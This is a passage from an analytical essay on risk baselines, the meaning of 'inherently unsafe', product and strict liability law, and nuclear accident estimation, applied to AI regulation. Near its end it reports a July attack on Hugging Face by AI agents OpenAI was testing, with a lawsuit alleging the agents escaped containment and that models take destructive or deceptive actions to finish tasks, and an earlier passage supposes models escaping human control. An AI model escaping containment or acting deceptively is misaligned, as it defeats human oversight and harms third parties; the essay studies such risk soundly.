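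Suppose an amateur attacker has a 1 percent chance of success without AI, 2 percent with the best models of 2023, 6 percent with the company's previous model, 8 percent with a rival's model and 9 percent with the company's new model. The new model adds eight percentage points compared with no AI, seven compared with the 2023 models, three compared with the previous model and one compared with the rival's. A critic could correctly say that it adds eight points, and the company could correctly say that it adds one, because they are using different baselines.

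The view does put some limits on the choice of baseline, because a decision should be compared with what would happen if it went the other way. If the rival's model is already on sale and attackers can easily use it, a company cannot return the risk to its 2023 level by withholding its own model. But 2023 is still a useful reference point for measuring how much the danger has risen since then.

### Who bears the risk

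Starr compared everyone's total benefits with the total number of deaths. A chemical plant that saves each of a million customers ten pounds a year produces ten million pounds of annual benefit, but most of the danger may fall on the 500 people who live by the fence. Comparing totals would rule out an alternative that spread the risk more fairly if its total risk were slightly higher.

*Managing Technological Hazards* calls for a fairer distribution of risks and benefits, and warns that moving industry around the world can shift hazards to places without the knowledge or resources to control them. The country that loses a factory then looks safer, although the world as a whole may not be. The altered images are a clear case of the same problem in AI, because they give the people who make them what they want and only harm the people in them. Adding up everyone's gains and losses cannot answer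 the complaint of the people harmed, but analysts can at least report the gains and losses of each group separately.

### Many small steps

If each developer measures its new model against the latest one on the market, the baseline rises with every release. Suppose the models available today carry a one in 10,000 yearly chance of some catastrophe, and everyone agrees that a new release may raise the risk by at most a tenth. Six companies each release four models a year, and every release uses the full allowance. After one year the risk is almost ten times higher. After two years it is 97 times higher, or nearly one in 100, and no company has broken the rule. If they had all measured against the original one in 10,000, the second release would have exceeded the limit.

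The example uses the worst case for every release, but it shows why the type of rule matters. Williams and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be "globally at least as good" as the existing state of the art. That baseline moves too, but only towards greater safety. They also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

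Comparing a model with a rival also assumes that one dangerous model replaces another, but their risks may add up. A terrorist who could get help from one model may gain little from a second, but only if the terrorist knows about the first, can easily switch to it and gets nothing extra from using both. Accidents, by contrast, can add up without anyone choosing between models. If a model's bad medical advice harms one user in a million, each additional million users means one more person harmed on average. If each of two models independently has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99 percent.

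### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Thirteen AI developers had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these referred, openly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with a High level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. But *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer.

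The last condition is a better defence than it may look. Two companies that both obeyed it could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because neither could drop below the other. But a third company without such a rule could still lead both to weaken theirs, and outsiders often cannot tell how strong a competitor's safeguards are. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI was still applying the framework to Astra and linking to the April 2025 update.

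In its September 2025 framework, Google said it might adjust security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. In its 2025 framework, Meta treated a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Under a literal reading of Meta's test, if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would be critical, since the scenario could occur with the other one. Both companies have since published new frameworks, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, so these clauses are evidence only of their positions in 2025.

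Meta's problem has come up in law before. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. By 2025 the policy said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. A February 2026 rewrite went further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole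 industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

The July version puts conditions on arguments from marginal risk. If Anthropic thinks the industry's total risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with others in the industry, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must both approve. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own share is small. To judge how much its models help with new biological and chemical weapons, it compares them with a world that has only the best AI of 2023, so later releases don't raise the baseline.

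Competitors can also push Anthropic's standards up. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes its lead is significant. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it promises to match or exceed their overall risk reduction.

Anthropic defends itself by arguing that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In July it said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The reasoning is sound for a company that cannot influence the others, but every company in the race can use it, including those whose releases created the problem. A government, unlike any single company, can bind all of them at once. It should therefore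 compare the whole industry with common rules to the whole industry without them, and to do that it needs to know the total risk, however small each company's share.

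## Whether "inherently unsafe" can be given a testable meaning

Common rules can make an industry tolerably safe only if engineers know a way to build the technology that meets those rules. People who call a technology inherently unsafe often mean that no such way exists. But they also use the phrase for weaker claims that are much easier to prove, and they often switch from one claim to another during an argument.

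### Four readings of the phrase

In its weakest sense, "inherently unsafe" means that a thing could cause harm. This is true of everything, including kitchen knives, pillows, bathtubs and jars of peanuts, so in this sense the label doesn't help anyone decide what to ban.

"Inherently unsafe" might instead mean that something contains a hazard. Anyone can check this by looking, and it distinguishes some objects from others, since a knife has a sharp edge and a pillow does not. But it also applies to every ladder, gas cooker and swimming pool, and it doesn't specify how often people get hurt.

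A much stronger claim is that every feasible design exceeds the tolerable level of risk, so better engineering could not make the technology acceptable. Most people would say this is false of kitchen knives, since they keep them at home.

Finally, the speaker might mean that the thing is less safe than its alternatives, in which case the answer depends on which alternative you choose. Using a bread knife causes more cut fingers than buying sliced bread, but probably fewer than slicing a loaf with a razor blade would.

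A system can exceed the tolerance level and still be better than its alternatives, as a dangerous operation can be better than leaving a deadly disease untreated. A system can also be within the tolerance level and still be worse than an alternative, like the slightly worse of two good ladders.

Debates go wrong when people change what they mean by "inherently unsafe" partway through. An opponent of nuclear power may show that reactors contain a hazard, because spent fuel is deadly, and conclude that no reactor could be safe enough. A supporter may correctly reply that everything carries some risk, and conclude that reactors are acceptable. Neither addresses how low the risk of a good reactor could be. Perrow needed a claim about every feasible design to argue for abandoning nuclear power, and LeCun denies a claim of the same form about AI, so that is the meaning worth making precise.

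### Comparing the best design with the limit

On this reading, a kind of system is inherently unsafe in a stated context if the lowest risk among its feasible designs is above the tolerance level. Let F be the set of feasible designs, R(d, c) the risk of design d in context c, and T the tolerance level. The kind is inherently unsafe in context c if:

min R(d, c) > T, taking the minimum over every design d in F

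To apply the formula, an analyst estimates the risk of each design in the same context and compares the lowest estimate with the limit.

A design should count as feasible, and so belong to F, only if it does its job at a bearable cost. Otherwise F would include a reactor that is never switched on, which is very safe but produces no power. F also needs a date, because a claim that is true of everything engineers can build in 2026 may be false by 2050.

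The limit could come from HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people*, which suggests that a yearly risk of death is generally intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom someone else imposes the risk. HSE regards a risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a firm has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

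Suppose a company wants to make a pesticide from a toxic chemical, and engineers have proposed three designs. These are invented figures for the yearly risk of death to one resident:

| Design | Home beside the fence | Home two miles away |
|---|---|---|
| Tank in the open | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Tank in a sealed building | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| No tank, chemical made as needed | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 400,000 |

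If engineers only know how to build the two designs with tanks, the lowest risk beside the fence is 1 in 5,000. That is twice the limit for the public, so making this pesticide next to homes is inherently unsafe. Once someone works out how to run the plant without a tank, the lowest risk falls to 1 in 20,000, which is half the limit, so the claim is no longer true.

Distance can also reverse the verdict. If the two tank designs are the only options, a company that builds two miles from the nearest home can reduce the risk to 1 in 100,000. Even the open tank is within the limit at that distance, although an HSE inspector would still ask why the company had not chosen something better.

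The choice of limit matters just as much. If the home beside the fence were a lodge for the plant's caretaker, who is an employee, the limit would be 1 in 1,000. A risk of 1 in 5,000 would then be within the limit, even though the plant and the danger are the same. If a community refused any risk above 1 in a million, all three designs would fail in both places.

A limit on the risk to each person may also miss the risk of many people dying at once. Suppose 250 people live around the plant without a tank, 50 in each of five directions. A serious leak happens on average once in 4,000 years, and the gas drifts in one direction and kills everyone there. Each resident's yearly risk is 1 in 4,000 multiplied by the one-in-five chance that the gas drifts their way, or 1 in 20,000, which is within the limit for the public. But HSE also suggests that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable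 if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year, and the chance of this leak is 1 in 4,000. So anyone who uses the formula has to say which measure of risk they mean.

Real estimates are rarely this exact. If analysts can say only that the best design's risk beside the fence is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200,000, the formula can't settle the question. The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof, as it did with the homes at Runcorn.

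The claim that a technology is inherently unsafe is much easier to refute than to prove. A single working design that stays within the risk limit refutes it. Even a hundred bad designs don't prove it, because the next one could be good. A proof needs a reason that applies to designs nobody has drawn yet, such as a physical law or a cause of failure built into how the technology works.

### Whether the danger is still "inherent"

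The verdict on the pesticide plant changed when the location of the nearest home changed, which seems odd if being unsafe is an inherent property. The philosophical concept of a disposition, a tendency that shows itself only in certain conditions, is useful here. Fragility, for example, is the tendency to break when struck.

A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even if it would survive a fall, because the foam doesn't change the glass. Most hazards are like this. A sealed building can keep chlorine from harming people, but the chlorine is still as toxic as it would be in the open. Kletz preferred a remedy closer to replacing the glass with a steel cup.

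In *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003), the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argues that some dispositions depend on an object's surroundings, so two exact duplicates can differ in them. A key loses its power to open a particular door if someone changes the lock. Similarly, a town can lose its vulnerability to floods when engineers build a barrier several miles downstream, even though nothing in the town has changed.

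Being unsafe is more like being vulnerable than being fragile, because it depends on the surroundings. "Inherently unsafe" can therefore sensibly mean that no redesign would help in these surroundings, but not that the system would be unsafe in any surroundings. For example, an ice sculpture in a garden in July will melt whoever carves it, though the same sculpture would last for years in a freezer.

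"Unavoidably unsafe here" would be less misleading, because many listeners will take "inherently" to cover every possible setting. Saying that a system is unsafe in every setting is a stronger claim, since it means that even the best design in the most favourable realistic place exceeds the limit. Releasing a deadly and highly contagious virus would probably qualify, because no site is remote enough to stop it spreading. The claim is much harder to defend for most industrial plants.

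### A standard that a system could fail

The formula gives no answer until somebody has chosen a limit. David Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, made a related argument in a 2023 post, *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*. Engineers rate a metal rod for a certain load, temperature range and length of time, then test whether it meets that rating. Nobody had written anything similar for language models. Testers checked for known faults, but there was no agreed account of what a model must never do or where people should not use it. Manheim thought it was confused to call such a model safe, or even "partly safe". He concluded that a model is unsafe if its developer releases it without a stated use, a test against a relevant standard and a clear instruction not to use it for anything else.

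One reader objected with a thought experiment about two identical metal rods, each used as the same part in a car. The first meets a safety standard for that part, while the second exists in a world where nobody has written the standard. The car is equally safe with either rod, although it would be foolish to rely on the second. Another reader pointed out that people can talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is dangerous, even though there is no safety standard for bears.

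Manheim largely accepted the distinction between what is true and what people know. He suggested a clumsier title, to the effect that nobody can claim a system is safe in a specific way unless they can say what being unsafe in that way would look like.

The objectors are right that writing a standard doesn't make a rod stronger. But Manheim's narrower point still holds, and it applies equally to people who call AI inherently unsafe. They should be able to describe a design and a set of results that would change their minds. If they would reject every design, however low its risk, they are objecting to something other than risk.

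The standard need not always be precise. Another comment under the post observed that almost everyone would call a system unsafe if it killed 99 percent of life on Earth within ten years. The exact limit matters only when the risk of the best design is close to it. If the lowest achievable yearly risk of death were 1 in 10, the system would count as inherently unsafe under any of HSE's limits.

### What nuclear engineers may call inherently safe

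The nuclear industry had to settle a similar argument about the opposite phrase, "inherently safe." By the late 1980s, people were using it to describe new reactor designs, often without saying what they meant. The International Atomic Energy Agency brought engineers together to agree on definitions. Its *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) allows the phrase only with respect to a named hazard that the designers have eliminated.

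A plant that contains nothing combustible is inherently safe against fire, whatever else happens in an accident. To be inherently safe without qualification, a reactor would also need to have no radioactive fission products or heat from them, no chance of a runaway chain reaction, and no energy from high temperatures, high pressures or chemical reactions. This appeared impossible to the engineers for a power reactor of practical size, so they advised against calling any whole plant or reactor "inherently safe".

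They meant "inherently safe" to be absolute, in the way that a fire cannot start where there is nothing to burn. A safeguard does not meet that standard because it can fail, however unlikely that is. They also wanted a test that anyone who understood the plant could apply quickly, so they avoided numerical criteria, which depend on analysts' assumptions and computer programs. As a check, they required any definition to rule out calling Three Mile Island or Chernobyl inherently safe on the information available before the accidents.

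A plant can fail to be inherently safe without being inherently unsafe, and most useful machines are probably in that position. The simplest way of reversing this rule would make a plant inherently unsafe with respect to any hazard its designers have not eliminated, but that would include every reactor and every kitchen with a gas cooker. The IAEA engineers did not go that far. They accepted that where a hazard remains, engineers could add safeguards that made the plant's use acceptable "without undue risk".

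Under a better mirror rule, a kind of system would be inherently unsafe with respect to a named hazard if no feasible design kept the risk from that hazard below the limit. Naming the hazard shows engineers what they would have to fix and gives everyone else something to check.

But a plant that is safe against fire may still poison its neighbours, so it isn't necessarily safe, whereas a plant whose fire risk is intolerable is unsafe however well its engineers have dealt with poison. Someone who has proved that a system is inherently unsafe with respect to one hazard can therefore call it "inherently unsafe in this context" without naming the hazard. The nuclear engineers could never do the same with "inherently safe".

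Unlike the 1991 definitions, a mirror rule also can't avoid numbers. Anyone can see whether a plant contains something that burns, but judging whether every feasible plant carries too much risk of fire requires estimating probabilities, which brings back all the uncertainty that the engineers hoped to exclude.

### The American test for banning a product

American consumer product law contains a test very close to the formula. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal regulator, may ban a product only if it finds both that the product presents an unreasonable risk of injury and that "no feasible consumer product safety standard" would adequately protect the public from that risk. A safety standard tells manufacturers how to make or label a product, so the second finding means that no version the Commission could require would protect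 the public adequately.

The Commission used this power in 1988 against lawn darts, heavy metal-tipped darts that players threw at a ring on the grass. Sellers already had to put warnings on them and could not market them as toys, but children kept playing with them, and the darts had killed three children. The game needed a dart heavy and sharp enough to stick in the ground, which also made it able to pierce a child's skull.

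Companies still sell lawn games with blunt, weighted darts. If "lawn darts" includes these, a feasible safe design exists and the kind is not inherently unsafe. The ban made sense because it applied to pointed darts. Critics of a technology therefore have a reason to define it narrowly, which leaves fewer designs that might turn out to be safe, and defenders have a reason to define it broadly.

Congress has also banned some products itself. In 1988 it banned butyl nitrite, a chemical that some people inhale for its effects, but exempted commercial uses other than making products for people to inhale. The chemical is the same in both cases, so Congress was judging how it is used. In 2008 Congress banned children's toys containing more than 0.1 percent of any of three phthalates, chemicals used to soften plastic. Manufacturers could keep selling toys if they made them another way, which suggests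 that Congress saw the danger as a fault in the design.

### When no safer design exists

In a private lawsuit over a product's design, the lack of a safer design usually helps the manufacturer. Aaron Twerski and James Henderson were the principal drafters of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of American law that many courts follow. In *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009), they reviewed the following decade's decisions and found that in the great majority of states, a design-defect claim reaches a jury only if the injured person offers plausible proof of a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented or reduced the injury.

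Suppose a car seat collapses in a crash. The driver's lawyers have a case if they can show that a stronger seat would have cost a few dollars more and made the car safer overall, but not if every possible seat would have collapsed. The injured driver has to show that a safer version exists, while the Commission needs to show that no safer version is good enough. A manufacturer may therefore be better protected against lawsuits if its product is inherently unsafe than if it is merely badly designed.

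New Jersey's Supreme Court tried to close this gap in *O'Brien v. Muskin* (1983). A man had dived into an above-ground pool containing about three and a half feet of water. His hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom and he hit his head. The court held that a jury could find the pool defective even if nobody knew a better way to make the bottom, as long as the pool's risks outweighed its usefulness.

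Lawyers call this category liability, because it condemns a whole category of products rather than one version. In *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs*, Toke (1996) counts three American court decisions that accepted it, and says that legislation overrode all three. New Jersey passed its law in 1987. Twerski and Henderson write that American courts have "never" imposed category liability, which seems to contradict Toke's count, but they and Toke agree that the idea has not lasted.

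The main objection is that a jury can compare two car seats but is badly placed to decide whether the country should have alcohol, handguns or above-ground pools. Taking the alcohol out of whisky would protect people who drink too much but spoil the drink for everyone else. Twerski and Henderson think such choices belong to legislatures. Supporters answer that some buyers do not appreciate the risks, and that making manufacturers pay would discourage the most dangerous products and spread the cost of injuries among everyone who buys them.

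The objection is a good reason to keep these decisions away from juries, but it does not show that a whole category can never be too dangerous. A comment in Twerski and Henderson's *Restatement* allows that a court might find a product defective even if no safer alternative existed, provided the product was dangerous enough and of very little use. They say that critics had pressed them to include it, and that they hoped to "disarm" the idea by treating it narrowly. By 2009 no court had relied on the comment. A dissenting judge had wanted to apply it to bullets that opened into sharp claws on impact, and Iowa's Supreme Court had refused to apply it to a trampoline.

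These lawsuits also raise the question of how widely to define the kind. In a New York case, smokers argued that light cigarettes were a safer design of ordinary cigarettes. The court replied that light cigarettes were no substitute, so ruling for the smokers would condemn ordinary cigarettes as a category. The smokers needed a wide definition that treated light and ordinary cigarettes as two designs of one product, while the tobacco company needed a narrow one. In the debate over bans, by contrast, critics of a product do better with a narrow definition.

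### Acrylonitrile in Chicago

American law has another way of dealing with danger that care cannot remove. Under strict liability, a person pays for the harm an activity causes even if they were careful. Blasting is the standard example. Open Casebook's *Absolute and Strict Liability* calls its danger "inherent" because blasting remains dangerous even when the blaster takes all reasonable care.

In 1962, contractors digging a tunnel in Brooklyn set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a garage and wrecked it. Nobody tried to prove that the contractors had been careless. In a 1969 opinion included in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, New York's highest court ruled that blasters must pay for the damage they cause even without proof of carelessness. The court said it was deciding only who should bear the cost, not whether blasting was lawful or proper. In this part of the law, a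 finding that an activity is inherently dangerous makes the people who carry it out liable for the damage but does not ban the activity.

A lawsuit over a chemical spill near Chicago tested the limits of the idea. In January 1979 a railway tank car carrying 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid used to make acrylic fibres, began to leak in a yard south of the city. About 3,000 people had to leave their homes for a few hours. The clean-up cost the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, which ran the yard, $981,022.75. The railroad sued American Cyanamid, which had made the chemical and loaded the car.

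In *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co*, the trial judge, Moran (1987), held American Cyanamid strictly liable for a spill from a leaking tank car. Moran thought location was perhaps the most important factor, because a spill near homes does far more damage than one in open country. The car had a loose valve and a weak weld, but Moran considered these defects irrelevant. The test was whether the activity was dangerous in its "normal or nondefective state", since even a sound tank car can derail. Careful shippers might make a spill unlikely, but Moran did not see how they could eliminate the risk.

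An appeal court reversed the decision three years later. In *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co*, Posner (1990) wrote that abnormal danger is, in law at least, "a property not of substances, but of activities". The court therefore had to decide whether moving acrylonitrile by rail through a populated area was abnormally dangerous. Natural gas is flammable and poisonous too, but running a gas well is not an abnormally dangerous activity.

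Posner thought the danger of a spill was negligible if people maintained the car properly. He attributed the leak to carelessness rather than to the chemical corroding the valve, and thought negligence law, which makes careless people pay, was enough to deter that. Moran had remarked that moving large quantities of anything carries some risk, which Posner dismissed as a "truism". Acrylonitrile ranked 53rd for hazard among the 125 dangerous materials that railways carried most, so strict liability here would logically have covered the 52 above it. Shippers could not easily avoid cities, because the main railway lines meet in them, and a detour might mean a longer journey on worse track and so more accidents. Posner even suggested that the homes might be in the wrong place, rather than the chemicals.

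Later courts have repeated the line about activities and substances. Tort Law's *Causes of Action Under § 519 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts* (2016) describes a 2005 Nebraska ruling that relied on the line in a case about hydrogen sulphide. A Missouri court quoted it in 2019 in litigation over the weedkiller dicamba.

Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, thinks the result was sensible but doubts the official criteria Posner applied. Sykes would have preferred to decide the case on the ground that the railway had taken part in the same activity and accepted its risks. *Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History* (2023) calls Posner's reasoning "deeply flawed" and blames it for making courts too reluctant to find any activity abnormally dangerous.

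Shavell (2024) objects to a different part of the doctrine, the requirement that the activity be uncommon. This requirement excludes every common activity from strict liability, however dangerous, and Shavell would base strict liability on dangerousness alone. Shavell is surely right if the question is whether something is inherently unsafe, since an activity does not become less dangerous because more people take it up. The requirement makes more sense as a rough guide to which activities society values.

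Posner's distinction supports including context in the formula, because the same liquid can be acceptable in one place and not in another. But it does not settle the case, since Moran also considered where the activity took place and reached the opposite result. The two judges disagreed about how much risk remains when everyone is careful. Moran called the likelihood of a spill "fairly small" but the possible harm very great, while Posner called the danger "negligible". Neither description can be compared with a numerical limit.

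The law applies strict liability to wild animals as a category, so an owner has to pay for any injury the animal causes, however careful the owner was and however gentle the animal had seemed. It treats farm animals differently. In Washington State, a neighbour's ram that had been friendly for weeks knocked down an 82-year-old farmer and kept butting him for up to half an hour. The farmer asked the court to hold the owners of all rams strictly liable. It refused in 2015, partly because the temper that makes a ram dangerous is inseparable from its usefulness for breeding.

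The judges did not deny that rams are more dangerous than ewes. They reasoned that farmers need rams, that rams are naturally bad-tempered, and that owners already have to take precautions against this. A court can therefore accept that a danger is characteristic of a whole class and still tolerate that class because it is useful.

### California's complaint against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that the company was testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state sued under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. California is asking the court to stop the alleged practices, order the surrender of any profits from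 them, and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation.

Neither law requires the state to prove that every feasible AI model is too dangerous, and the state's lawyers do not argue that. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment without proper oversight to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that the company deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards during experiments and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. The complaint says that AI systems can bring great benefits if companies develop them safely.

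This places the danger in the engineering and in the whole system in use. Like Posner, the state's lawyers focus on an activity, here testing powerful agents without adequate containment. They also describe a hazard in the models themselves, which they say behave unpredictably and often take destructive or deceptive actions to complete a task. But they treat that hazard as a reason for stronger safeguards, much as a judge might treat a ram's temper.

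A strict liability claim for an abnormally dangerous activity would have been closer to a claim that the technology is inherently unsafe. Under the most recent *Restatement*, the state would have had to show that testing such agents creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that such testing is not in common use. Evidence that OpenAI was careless would not have helped prove the first point and might have undermined it, because if better containment would have prevented the attack, reasonable care would have been enough to prevent it.

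OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a somewhat persuasive defence against a charge of carelessness, but it also gives a critic of the technology a better argument than the one the state's lawyers used. If every major developer has the same problem, the cause may be something their models share, which better management at one company would not remove. The critic would still have to explain why no feasible change to the models or their containment could bring the risk below the limit in order to show that AI of this kind is inherently unsafe.

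## Accident records or design analysis: the case of nuclear power

Comparing the best feasible design with a limit requires an estimate of its risk, which engineers have been trying to produce for nuclear reactors for more than half a century. One method uses a plant's design to calculate how often its parts could fail together. The other divides the number of past accidents by the total time that reactors have run. The historical accident rate is about six times higher than a typical design estimate for the reactors now operating, and thousands of times higher than the estimates for the newest designs.

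Both methods usually count core damage, meaning that the fuel has overheated badly enough to release radioactive material that could harm the public if it escaped. Core damage does not always cause a disaster, because a strong building around the reactor may hold the material in. Its frequency is usually given per reactor-year, which is one reactor running for one year.

### Working from the drawings

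A probabilistic risk assessment begins with a list of things that could go wrong. For each one, analysts draw an event tree, which follows the accident forward and branches according to whether each safeguard works. Here is one path through such a tree, with invented figures:

1. The plant loses its connection to the grid, which happens once in 20 years.
2. Both backup generators fail to start, which happens once in 10,000 attempts.
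3. The crew fails to restore power before the fuel overheats, which happens one time in 10.

Multiplying the three gives a yearly chance of 1 in 2 million. Analysts repeat this for thousands of paths and add up the results.

The figure for the generators comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. If each generator fails to start once in 100 attempts, and they fail independently, both will fail once in 10,000. But if they share a fuel tank, and contaminated fuel stops both of them once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000, and the chance of core damage by this path rises to about 1 in 180,000 a year. An analyst who overlooked the shared tank would underestimate the chance of this accident by a factor of eleven, even if the arithmetic were correct.

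Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the first comprehensive assessment of reactor risk based on design analysis, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). His team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. To estimate deaths, they ran 140,000 combinations of release, weather and nearby population. They concluded that 100 reactors together had about a one in a million chance per year of an accident that killed 1,000 people, roughly the chance of a meteorite striking an American population centre.

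According to an NRC history, the summary presented these low figures with an assurance that "belied its underlying uncertainty". Critics attacked the calculations, and the NRC set up an outside review. In 1978 the NRC announced that it did not consider the study's estimates of overall risk reliable (Raju 2014, *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*).

Regulators still use the method. In 2025 the NRC's staff reviewed the US460, a small American reactor from the company NuScale that relies on passive cooling and so has fewer pumps and valves that could fail. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Evaluation* puts the reactor's chance of core damage at about 1 in 10 million a year or less, 500 times lower than Rasmussen's figure. Over a third of that risk comes from a crane dropping a reactor module while moving it for refuelling, an accident that cannot happen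 where the reactor stays in place.

Nobody has built a US460, so the analysts had no operating experience to draw on. They also had no site, and therefore no local earthquake record. They examined how strong an earthquake the plant could survive but not how often one would occur, so the 1 in 10 million figure is not a complete estimate of the risk at any real site.

### Counting the accidents

The historical method, which looks simpler, still requires someone to decide which accidents to count. Raju includes only those at commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted. That leaves six accidents: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986), Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and Fukushima in Japan (2011). Fukushima damaged three reactor cores, bringing the total to eight. The accidents varied widely in severity.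 The first one at Saint-Laurent melted about 50 kilograms of fuel, while Chernobyl spread radioactive material across Europe.

The world's reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years by the end of 2012. If about 390 reactors have run since then, the total by the end of 2026 is roughly 20,700. If there has been no other meltdown, six accidents in that time amount to one per 3,450 reactor-years, and eight damaged cores amount to one per 2,600.

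Raju prefers to count cores rather than accidents, because each of the three Fukushima reactors also contributed its own years to the total. That is the right choice for estimating the average risk at a single reactor, but counting accidents is better for estimating how often the world will face a nuclear emergency. At one accident per 3,450 reactor-years, 390 reactors would have one about every nine years.

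Six accidents is a small number, so chance could have made the count much higher or lower. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report for the NRC, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) calculated that, given six events in 15,400 reactor-years, there is a 90 percent chance that the true rate is between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 1,400 per reactor-year. The same method applied to six accidents in 20,700 reactor-years gives a range of about 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 1,900.

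The range accounts for chance but not for disagreement about which events to count. Siu and colleagues also used six events, but their list differs from Raju's. They included the Fermi reactor near Detroit, which Raju leaves out as experimental, and counted Fukushima three times, but omitted Saint-Laurent and Greifswald. The several published estimates they compared run from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, depending on what each analyst counted.

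### Why the two methods disagree

Siu and colleagues also collected design-based estimates of the yearly chance of core damage at 61 American reactors. The estimates ranged from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000, with an average of 1 in 20,000. The NRC's goal is to stay below 1 in 10,000, and the rate in the world's accident record is about three times that. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) makes the same comparison with a shorter list, and finds three to five core-damage events where a rate of 1 in 10,000 would have produced about one.

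Luck could explain the American part of the gap. American water-cooled reactors had one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in their first 3,839 reactor-years. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one accident in that time would be about 17 percent, which is low but not remarkable. Luck is a poor explanation for the worldwide record, because at the same rate 20,700 reactor-years should produce about one accident, and the chance of six or more is about 1 in 1,400. Either reactors elsewhere have been more dangerous than the American estimates imply, or the estimates are too low, or both.

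The estimates are suspect partly because analysts can include only the accidents they think of. Rasmussen's team admitted that there was "no way of proving" they had found every important sequence. Their study contained only a cursory analysis of the 1975 fire that damaged the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, though later assessments modelled fires in detail. Analysts then added shutdowns, after a French study found that core damage could, in some conditions, be as likely during a shutdown as at full power. Omitting an accident always lowers the estimated total, so these errors do not cancel out.

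Another reason is that one cause can disable several safeguards. In 1966 General Electric calculated a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophe by assuming that three major subsystems would each fail once in a hundred years and multiplying the three probabilities. Raju applies similar reasoning to Fukushima, which had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, and they failed independently, the chance that exactly 12 would fail would be roughly 1 in 85 billion. In March 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. It would have been more useful to estimate how often a wave that high would reach the plant. If that was once in 1,000 years, adding more generators in the same place would hardly have helped.

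Competent analysts would not now treat those generators as independent, since Rasmussen's team had already shown that shared causes matter. But analysts still need to know how often the shared cause occurs, and Siu and colleagues acknowledge that methods for analyzing some outside hazards, including tsunamis, are less mature than those for failures within the plant.

Human behaviour is even harder to model in a fault tree. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, objects that the assessments assume workers make far fewer mistakes than experience shows. It says they also assume that ageing does no damage and that plants always obey the safety rules, although operators report more than a thousand violations a year. Siu and colleagues concede part of this, saying that the published ranges typically leave out ageing and sabotage, and cover uncertainty about the inputs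 but not about the model itself. Even with these omissions, the top of the range is often ten times the bottom.

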